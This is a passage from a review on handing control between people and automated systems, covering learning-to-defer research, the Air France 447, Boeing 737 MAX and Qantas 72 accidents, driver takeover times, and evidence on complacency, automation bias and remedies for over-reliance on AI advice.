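Engineers can also train software to decide which cases to leave to a person, a method called learning to defer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) explains the standard version, in which the training data include the correct answer and a person's answer for each case. One part of the software learns to answer, and another learns when to defer. Engineers can train both together by treating "defer" as one more possible answer and rewarding it whenever the person was right.

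The ideal rule is for the machine to defer when the person is at least as likely to be right. If the machine has an 80% chance of being right, it should defer to a calm expert who would be right 90% of the time, but not to the same expert if fear has reduced that to 70%. The standard version of this rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. A rule for overrides should weigh mistakes by the harm they cause, because a crash does more harm than a needless jolt of the brakes.

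Most such systems also assume that a person's accuracy stays the same. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose success at recognising healthy mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. They therefore built a system that accounts for when a case comes up and whether the person's recent answers were correct.

The researchers tested the adaptive system on photographs of everyday objects, with three simulated people whose accuracy changed over time as real volunteers' did. Compared with a fixed rule, the system raised the combined accuracy of person and machine by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. When the researchers replayed the volunteers' actual answers, the gains were similar, though the smallest could have been due to chance.

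Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of decline. Withholding all information about recent answers reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 points. This is discouraging for acute stress, because a sudden fright doesn't follow a pattern the way tiredness over a shift may. When a person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly by 15 points for a while, recent answers added more, but still at most 0.58 points. A startled pilot may also have just one decision to make, which leaves no recent answers to learn from.

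Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, account for the fatigue that each case handed over by the machine adds to the person. Their system gives the machine more cases as a simulated expert tires. Sharing the work beat either working alone when the expert tired, but not when the expert stayed above 80% accuracy. A machine that adapts to the person is therefore most useful when the person's accuracy really changes. One test used a fatigue curve from real mammogram readers, but the experts making the decisions were always simulated.

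*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests software that keeps learning during use, including with experts who drift between perfect accuracy and guessing. But Mou and colleagues point out that a system can measure whether the person is right only when it defers to them. If it rarely defers, it may not detect that they have recovered. They suggest deferring occasionally to check, which is reasonable for sorting photographs but dangerous when an aircraft is close to the ground.

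None of this work shows that a learned rule can track how someone's accuracy changes during a few seconds of fear. For now, designers would do better to estimate p for each type of emergency from the simulator tests described earlier.

A learned rule is also harder to check than a fixed one. The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found nine systems that learned when or how to intervene and six that used fixed rules or thresholds. Engineers can inspect fixed rules, but they fail easily when conditions change. Learned rules can adapt to each user, but almost none of the reviewed work addressed what such a system should be allowed to do, and to whom. One compromise is to learn p from data but write down B, C and the threshold separately, so a regulator or a pilots' union can see how many needless interventions the designer accepted for each accident prevented.

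## Taking control and giving it back

A machine can take over or hand back control at the right moment and still cause an accident during the transfer. The person and the machine might both act and work against each other, or neither might act because the person thinks the machine is doing the job. The person also might not know which mode the machine is in, meaning which parts of the task it is carrying out. In July 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 let their speed fall too low on the approach to San Francisco because they believed the autothrottle was maintaining it, when an earlier mode change had stopped it from doing so. The aircraft hit a seawall and three passengers died.

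The same problem occurs on ships. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covered 100 studies of autonomous ships and found that unsafe actions by human operators cluster in handovers and emergencies.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. According to the final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers received inconsistent speeds, so the autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust did too. The flight controls switched to a mode without the protections that normally stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the wings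 meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

The pilot flying took the controls and pulled the nose up much too sharply for that altitude. The BEA attributes this first reaction to startle and emotional shock, made worse by a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude. It is less sure why he kept pulling, and suggests several reasons, including mental overload and an earlier wish to climb. Within a minute the aircraft was stalling. It hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

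The crew probably needed to do very little in that first minute. Even without its protections, the aircraft flew a nearly level path unless a pilot pushed or pulled the stick, though it needed gentle corrections to keep its wings level. The left display showed false speeds for 29 seconds, and the right for at most 61 seconds.

The aircraft's signals made this harder to see. Its computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the messages to the crew listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the main stall warning. The guidance bars that show a pilot where to point the nose disappeared and came back by themselves, and at times they indicated that he should pitch up.

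The stall warning was misleading. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. It then stopped because the measured speed had fallen so low that the software treated the data as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling up, which silenced it.

The co-pilots also lost track of who was flying. One took control from the other, who took it back almost immediately without saying so, and later both moved their sidesticks at once. On this aircraft, one pilot can't easily see what the other is doing with the stick.

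Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control, so the handover did not make the accident inevitable. But the BEA found that those crews had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed either, and nearly all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. The accident was therefore not just the failure of one weak crew. The automation had flown the plane while conditions were easy, then handed control to the pilots without explanation when almost anyone would have been startled.

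### The Boeing 737 MAX

Software on the 737 MAX intervened against crews who were flying by hand. Boeing designed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to improve handling when the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, was too high. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes Indonesia's final accident report, which lists MCAS's reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor as a contributing factor. Pilots could stop each push with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS pushed again five seconds later.

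A sensor gave wrong readings on both Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019.

Boeing assumed that a crew would notice an unwanted push, counter it at once and, if it continued, switch off the motor that moves the stabiliser. Indonesian investigators put the assumed response time at three seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). A US congressional report put it at four, according to Fortune (2020). Yet in a 2012 simulator trial, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that Boeing did not tell the FAA about those early trials.

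The table compares the assumption with what pilots did. The details of the three flights come from *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator.

| Pilots | Response to MCAS | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's assumed crew | Counter the push within three or four seconds, then switch off the motor if it continues | Crew keeps control |
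| Boeing test pilot, 2012 | Took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator | Pilot judged the failure "catastrophic" |
| Lion Air crew on the flight before the accident | Countered several pushes, switched off the motor, tried it again, then left it off | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610 | Countered more than 20 pushes in six minutes, but not fully at the end | All 189 people died |
| Ethiopian 302 | Partly countered one push and fully countered the next, switched off the motor, then apparently switched it back on about half a minute before impact | All 157 people died |

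Boeing's simulator tests were easier than the real emergencies. Boeing moved the stabiliser but left out the other effects of a bad sensor. The real crews also had to deal with a control column that shook to warn of a stall, and alerts that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots.

The Lion Air crews also had no description of MCAS. Indonesian investigators said this gap in the manuals and training made it harder for them to respond properly (The Jakarta Post, 2019). The accident crew extended the wing flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted, so the pushes stopped, but the crew had no way to know why. When they retracted the flaps, the pushes resumed.

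Ignorance explains the Ethiopian accident less well. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had ordered that the flight manual describe the symptoms and instruct pilots to leave the motor off. The Ethiopian crew did switch it off, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The switches they had correctly used to stop MCAS also disabled their electric control of the stabiliser, which was the easiest way to correct its position. This may be why they turned the motor back on. Fear may have contributed to both accidents, but the workload and the design were enough to make them likely without it.

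### Qantas 72

Checking several sensors reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an A330, was cruising off Western Australia. Its computers compared three measurements of angle of attack. If one of the two they mainly used diverged from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. *In-flight upset* (2011), a report by Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB, explains that one unit began sending brief false readings. The check could not handle false readings 1.2 seconds apart, so the computers pushed the nose down.

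The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone without a seat belt on against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The captain, Kevin Sullivan, later described pulling back on his sidestick and at first getting no response. The computers pushed the nose down again, less severely, within three minutes. The crew landed at the nearest suitable airport about 50 minutes after the first dive.

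This was the only such failure in more than 28 million flight hours, and Airbus has since redesigned the check. Air France 447 was the same type of aircraft. The two flights show that when sensors fail, software that hands control back may leave a startled crew with an aircraft they don't understand, while software that keeps control may act on false data.

### How long drivers need

Some cars drive themselves until they meet a situation they can't handle, then ask the driver to take over. Takeover time is usually the delay between this request and the driver's first response, such as steering or braking. In 2019 Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and others combined 129 studies and found that it averaged about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet, or doing something that took their eyes off the road. They responded faster if the situation was urgent, they had already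 practised a takeover, or the request included a sound or vibration.

The deadline for a driver to take back control from an automated car should not be based on the average time, because the slowest drivers also have to take over safely. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent, and they were typically slower when they had been reading. Drivers can also resume control before they are able to drive well. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

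Deciding what to do takes time too. In the 2025 study of drivers' responses to a car's suggestions, Zhang and colleagues gave 54 people 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to make a choice. Participants watched an automated car on a monitor, heard its advice on avoiding a collision, overtaking or choosing a route, and pressed one of two keys. They had been told the advice was 90% accurate. The researchers scored each choice by how people had rated its possible outcomes.

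| Time to decide | Shortfall from the best possible score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 49% |
| 1.5 seconds | 38% |
| 2.5 seconds | 24% |
| No limit (companion experiment) | 15% |

With no time limit, people took 3.5 seconds on average to decide. When they had only half a second, they followed the car's collision advice more often, and chose the cautious option more often in the other two tasks. One participant said there was no time to think, only to press whatever the voice had suggested.

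Choosing quickly was also easier than it would be on a real road. The participants were watching the screen with a finger near the key, timing began only after the car had finished speaking, and they were in no physical danger. A driver given three seconds' notice by a car may therefore respond quickly but with barely any thought.

### Designing the handover

A designer can reduce these dangers in six ways, but each has drawbacks.

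1. Announce the change and the reason for it. The A330 announced that its autopilot had disconnected, but not that its speed readings were unreliable. A better message would also have given the first action to take, such as holding the nose and thrust steady. The NTSB recommended that aircraft tell pilots which action matters most when several alerts occur together. However, the software may misdiagnose the fault, and a confident wrong instruction could be worse than none. Extra sounds also lose their effect. Zhang and colleagues tried warning beeps on eight people, who reached 79% of the best possible score when the beeps came only before decisions that people tended to get wrong. They reached 41% when the beeps came every time and 29% without any. Eight people are too few to establish the size of the benefit.

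2. Make the mode visible. People should be able to see at a glance what the machine is controlling. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the 737 MAX records that Boeing rejected the idea of an indicator light for MCAS. But people under pressure can miss even a large signal. A wheel beside the 737 pilots' knees turns whenever the stabiliser moves, and Boeing had counted on crews noticing it. Linking two pilots' sticks so that they move together would show each pilot what the other is doing, but it adds weight and parts that can jam.

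3. Allow a deliberate override that panic won't trigger by accident. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping lets drivers override the system by steering, but only above a threshold meant to exclude unintended movements. A high threshold protects against a startled jerk of the wheel, but it can also delay a driver who is right. Designers should therefore set it by testing people who have just been startled. The control should also disable only the faulty function, unlike the switches on the 737 MAX.

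4. Cross-check the sensors. Boeing has since changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors and does not act if they disagree. With two sensors, software can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so it has to stop working. Three sensors allow a majority vote, but the ice on Air France 447 affected several probes at once. Sensors that work on different principles are less likely to fail together. More sensors also mean more disagreements, though, and each could cause another sudden handover.

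5. Return control in steps. On Air France 447, software could have used the gyroscopes, which don't depend on airspeed, to hold the wings level and the nose steady for a minute. The crew could have worked out the problem and then taken over when ready. But sharing control can itself confuse people about who is doing what, and a machine that quietly compensates for a fault may hide it until it can no longer cope. A car about to leave its lane has no time for steps.

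6. Have a safe state for when no one takes over. Under the same UN regulation, a car that gets no response to its request must wait at least 10 seconds in most cases, then slow to a stop. An aircraft can't stop, but it may be able to hold level flight, and a ship may be able to slow down or hold its position. No such state is safe everywhere, since a level aircraft may have mountains ahead of it.

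### Intervening part-way

With many machines, people can only let them run or switch them off. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues for a temporary intervention, after which the machine resumes by itself. For example, automatic braking in trucks sometimes reacts needlessly when a car joins the motorway close in front. Some drivers switch it off at such places and occasionally forget to switch it back on. A pause button would turn the braking back on after a set time and notify the driver. People may also use a pause more readily than an emergency stop, which can require a slow and awkward restart.

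Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they take. The easiest is a pause, as when a driver stops an automatic parking manoeuvre until some children have passed. The next two are steering for a while and changing a setting for this occasion only, such as how close the car may come to a tree. The three hardest are experimenting with settings, changing them for a future period, and adjusting several connected systems at once. Herrmann derived these levels from a theory of how people plan their actions, not from experiments. If the order is right, a frightened person could probably manage only the first level or two, so designers should not rely on the others in an emergency.

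Letting a machine resume control automatically carries a serious risk, as MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX showed. When pilots interrupted it with their switches, it resumed five seconds later with the same false data. A timed pause suits a machine that has misjudged a temporary situation, but not one with a broken sensor, so the machine should check its data before it resumes.

Herrmann also suggests that when people keep making the same intervention, someone should consider changing the system permanently. In an emergency, the software could apply a version of this rule by no longer intervening after a person has opposed it several times. That might have saved Lion Air 610, whose crew countered MCAS more than 20 times. But the pilot of Air France 447 kept pulling the nose up despite a correct stall warning. Repeated opposition doesn't show who is wrong, so the software should look for an independent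 measurement before it stops or continues to intervene.

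## Complacency and over-reliance

A person can take over from a machine quickly only if they have been following what it was doing, and people tend to stop following machines that rarely fail. Someone with several jobs to do gives most attention to the ones that keep going wrong, so they are least prepared when a reliable machine fails.

A more reliable machine can be safer overall even if people miss a larger share of its failures. Suppose people miss 20% of the failures of a machine that fails once in 10 uses, and 70% of the failures of one that fails once in 100. The first machine leaves 2 uncorrected failures per 100 uses and the second leaves 0.7, but each of the second machine's failures is more than three times as likely to go uncorrected. A designer who tested people only on the first machine would badly overestimate how well they would catch the second machine's failures.

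### Why people stop checking

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and cockpits. Designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave the operators whatever tasks they don't know how to automate. Those tasks are usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

Monitoring a machine and taking over when it fails both become harder as the machine improves. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display on which almost nothing happened for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators who rarely control the process by hand lose their fine timing. They also lack an up-to-date picture of the plant, which operators of manual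 plants built by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. When the machine fails, something unusual is probably happening, so taking over requires more skill than normal from operators who are out of practice.

If a company installed a computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, the operator can't check each decision as it happens, only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

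She argued from experience and earlier research. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested the idea on 40 people in two experiments. In four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator, participants kept the aircraft on course and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic routine detected some malfunctions and missed others. The share it detected stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

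After about 20 minutes, people using the routine with constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths in the group with varying reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures, however reliable the routine was. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them because the other tasks drew their attention away.

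The experiment is better evidence about constancy than about high reliability. Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo tested reliability itself and reported in 2007 that people monitored less well as the automation became more reliable.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missing a failure doesn't prove someone was complacent. A person who divides their attention optimally among three tasks will still miss some things. To show complacency, researchers have to compare how often people check with how often they should. Some later experimenters did this by recording which readings people opened before accepting a diagnosis, and they found that many people checked too little. The distinction is useful because training might help a complacent operator, while an overloaded one needs fewer tasks.

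In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias both arise from how people direct their attention. In both, people give too little attention to the raw data, and each uneventful shift then seems to confirm that checking was unnecessary. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that neither practice nor simple instructions would remove them.

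Linda Skitka and colleagues showed in 1999 how strong automation bias can be. Students in a simulated cockpit had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that occasionally erred. When the aid failed to flag an event, its users missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. Manzey's team later found that some people follow wrong advice even after looking at the readings that disprove it, so displaying the right data is not enough to prevent these errors.

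### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

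The operator had been at the wheel for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB. *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, in Bus & Motorcoach News, reports that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. Investigators judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

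Uber did not allow its operators to use phones while driving, but it had also given one person a task that Bainbridge and Parasuraman's work suggests people do badly. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut its crews from two operators to one less than five months earlier, and that the unit had no formal safety plan. The NTSB listed Uber's poor oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency among the contributing causes.

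Uber also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, which didn't depend on anyone's attention, whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Uber's software also waited one second before braking hard, to reduce needless braking. This can be a reasonable trade-off when a driver is alert, but Uber had no good reason to assume the driver would be.

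### Doctors given wrong advice

Wrong advice that seems to come from an AI can mislead even experienced doctors. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

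These gaps may exaggerate the harm from wrong advice. Nobody read the images without a suggestion, so some of the 80% may reflect help from right advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues measured the two effects separately in a study of 457 American hospital clinicians, also published in 2023. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73% of written cases correctly. An ordinary model raised this by about 3 percentage points, and a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had used did not significantly reduce the harm.

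Training people in the weaknesses of AI may not prevent over-reliance. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors advice from a language model on six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output. Half received advice with errors planted in three of the cases. Everyone was free to ignore the advice, but the doctors given the errors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. This is discouraging for any safeguard that relies on users being aware of AI's weaknesses, as EU law partly does.

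These doctors had no patient in front of them and couldn't order another test or ask a colleague, so the effect could be smaller in a hospital. But the planted errors were far more common than a good system's errors would be, which should have made the doctors more suspicious. Users have much less reason to check a system that errs once in several hundred cases.

### The false intelligence report

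The intelligence report mentioned earlier, which wrongly placed nuclear-weapon parts on a Chinese ship, circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported this for CNN, citing unnamed sources, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account, in which four people familiar with the episode said the military had made plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third person said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked into the report more closely only just before the operation, and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false". In that person's judgement it "almost started a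 war", though nobody can know how China would have reacted to a boarding.

CNN's reporting, as summarised in Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), makes some of the AI's role fairly clear. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard official intelligence report, and circulated the report.

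CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Nobody has published the chatbot's answer or explained what the analyst did to check it. Keating points out that it is also unclear from CNN's account how officials eventually found the error.

Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That is the most likely reading, but it assumes the analyst could have checked the answer and didn't. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always passed on claims without questioning where the data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see the source. A careless analyst without a chatbot might have made a similar mistake,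 though perhaps more slowly and less convincingly.

The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Commanders are used to trusting reports in that format, and CNN's sources said officials learned of the AI's role only when they dug deeper. Earlier readers may therefore have over-relied on what they thought was a colleague's work. A designer could reduce this risk by labeling every machine-produced conclusion and linking it to the evidence, in a form that survives when someone pastes the text into another document.

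None of the sources described the analyst or the commanders as frightened. The case is evidence that people over-rely on machines in wartime, when mistakes do the most harm, but not that they do so out of fear.

### Does pressure make it worse?

Emotional pressure could plausibly make people rely on an AI too much or too little. Checking a recommendation takes time and working memory, so a rushed or stressed person might accept whatever the AI recommends. But stress can also make people more wary, which might lead them to reject good advice.

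Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026), in *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*, found some support for each. At Tsinghua University in Beijing, they had 36 people read about a Covid-19 emergency and imagine themselves in it for three minutes. The severity of the emergency varied between three groups of 12. Participants then planned schedules and chose supplies for a quarantine. After each choice, they saw a recommendation from an AI adviser and could change their minds.

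The high-stress group trusted the adviser less, rating it 3.7 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.7 in the low-stress group. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how often they took its advice. When choosing supplies for a group of people, highly stressed participants switched to the AI's choice more often, in 55% of disagreements compared with 30%. With so few participants, the true difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to more than 50 percentage points. Half of the highly stressed participants said in interviews that they considered or followed the AI's suggestions more when other people were affected.

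Yang and colleagues also measured activity at 19 points over the front of the brain. Under high stress, the number of active points fell from nine when people decided alone to four when they had advice. Under low stress, it rose from three to seven. The researchers take this as possible evidence of lower trust, but it could equally mean that stressed people had stopped thinking the choice through. The choices had no right answers, so the experiment could not show whether anyone relied on the AI too much. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that asking people to imagine an emergency was a weak way to induce stress.

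*Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, by McGuire and Bernkopf, used a stronger method, but its result is hard to interpret. The study used the mock interview and mental arithmetic of the Trier test to induce stress, and paid some participants for good performance. Participants then learned patterns with advice from two AI partners, one more reliable than the other. Both stress and payment affected reliance on the more reliable partner, payment more so. Participants took longest to reject that partner's advice when both stressed and paid. McGuire and Bernkopf suggest that these participants were thinking harder before disagreeing, which doesn't fit the idea that stressed people simply obey.

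A few studies have looked at time pressure. Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate how much of a tissue sample was tumour, with and without AI. In about 7% of cases, experts abandoned a correct estimate because of wrong AI advice. A time limit did not make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In the driving experiment by Zhang and colleagues, rushed participants followed the car's collision advice more often. This was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was usually right and they had no time to do better.

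The evidence is therefore too thin and mixed for a designer to assume that fear makes users obedient or defiant. It is safer to assume that people with very little time will not check the AI's advice, whatever they feel, and to test the effect of fear with the actual users and task.

### Skills that fade

Over-reliance on AI can also do harm after the AI is switched off. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

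In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for factors including the patients' age and sex. One explanation is that the doctors had come to depend on the AI's highlighting and searched less carefully without it.

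But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else could have changed at the same time. The number of examinations rose by about three-quarters, from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations in the later period, less than they had found without it before. Unless the AI didn't help or made detection worse, this suggests that workload or the mix of patients had changed too. Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, though they could have changed their habits.

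A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them work without it. Until then, the Polish result doesn't prove that AI makes doctors worse, but it is a reason to monitor unaided performance wherever AI might be unavailable.

### Trusting too little

People also give up on machines that would have helped them. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported five experiments in which people made forecasts, such as how well business students would do. Participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a person. They seemed to forgive people more readily for the same mistakes.

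People don't always show this aversion. Jennifer Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that people usually gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Experienced forecasters gave it less weight, and their accuracy suffered. One difference from the studies that found aversion is that Logg's participants generally had not seen the algorithm fail. A user may therefore trust a machine too much at first and too little after one memorable error.

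Frequent false alarms are the more common cause in workplaces, according to *Humans and Automation*, a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Victor Riley. Designers often set alarm thresholds without considering how rare the danger is. Conklin and colleagues cite a survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and considered 83% false. A worker who ignores most of those alerts is being reasonable, as the Copenhagen dispatchers may have been.

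Workers may also reject a machine because it takes away the interesting part of their job. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. Running the process manually may have kept the operators' skills sharp.

Reducing alert overload can cause complacency. Conklin and colleagues warn that if their proposed software hid low-value alerts from an overloaded submarine crew, the crew might approve whatever remained without reading it. Dietvorst's team found in an experiment that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing adjustments suits forecasts better than emergency manoeuvres, where a slight change could cause a crash.

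### Remedies and what they cost

Some of the best direct evidence on reducing over-reliance supports asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other ways of making people think, with 199 participants who chose healthier ingredients for meals. As a group, the three methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants also disliked the designs that worked best. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who recorded an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, so the method may replace some over-reliance with stubbornness.

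Showing the machine's uncertainty has worked in a setting close to a real emergency. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter had 30 instructor pilots fly a simulator with an aid that diagnosed ice on the wings or tail. The two kinds of icing need opposite responses, so wrong advice is dangerous. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a wrong response than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. The method depends on accurate confidence estimates. A chatbot that misreads a cargo manifest may give no sign of doubt, and showing high confidence in a wrong answer could worsen automation bias.

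Planted errors keep people looking for something they rarely see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, later improved performance. Airport security uses a similar method, inserting pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In 2008 J. Elin Bahner and colleagues found that people who had experienced an automated system's failures during training checked it more carefully afterwards, though some still followed wrong advice. Bainbridge warned against making the working system fail more often, because operators would then stop trusting it. The software should therefore remove each planted error before anyone acts on it.

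Regular manual practice is sensible but less well tested as a cure for over-reliance. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is too dangerous. The practice has to exercise thinking as well as handling. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their handling skills were mostly intact, even if they rarely flew by hand. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position, planning the next step and recognising a failed instrument, and an hour of hand-flying a familiar approach would do little for those skills.

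Logging overrides has the weakest direct evidence. If people know someone will ask about their decisions, a log may encourage them to check. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students made fewer automation errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or their accuracy. Making them accountable for other things, such as speed, did not help in the same way. Conklin and colleagues want software to keep every alert it handles by itself and regularly send some to a person for review, but they have not tested this.

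These remedies differ in what they cost when seconds count.

| Remedy | Cost during an emergency | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing advice | The full time of an unaided decision | Diagnoses, intelligence reports and other decisions with minutes to spare |
| Show uncertainty | A glance if the display uses one plain signal, longer if it uses numbers | Advice that a person can still reverse |
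| Plant errors | None if testers keep to training and quiet periods, but people may mistake a real alarm for a test | Screening and long periods of monitoring |
| Practise by hand | None, though it takes time beforehand and routine work may suffer during practice | Tasks a person must take over when the machine fails |
| Log overrides | None if automatic, but having to type a reason may delay or discourage a correct override | Every system, with reasons added afterwards |

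Checking a computer aid can make performance worse. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators still made every decision themselves, so checking the computer only added to their work. She concluded that only a reliable automatic response is adequate for failures that develop within a few seconds. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system. Adding a person to monitor it would do little to improve safety, even though the system would look safer.

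### Signs in the logs

The rate at which people accept a machine's output is a poor measure of over-reliance. Suppose a machine is right 98% of the time and its users accept 99% of its right answers. A careful user who accepts 10% of the wrong answers will accept 97.2% of all answers, while a careless user who accepts 90% of the wrong answers will accept 98.8%. A manager would hardly notice the difference, although the careless user lets through nine times as many errors.

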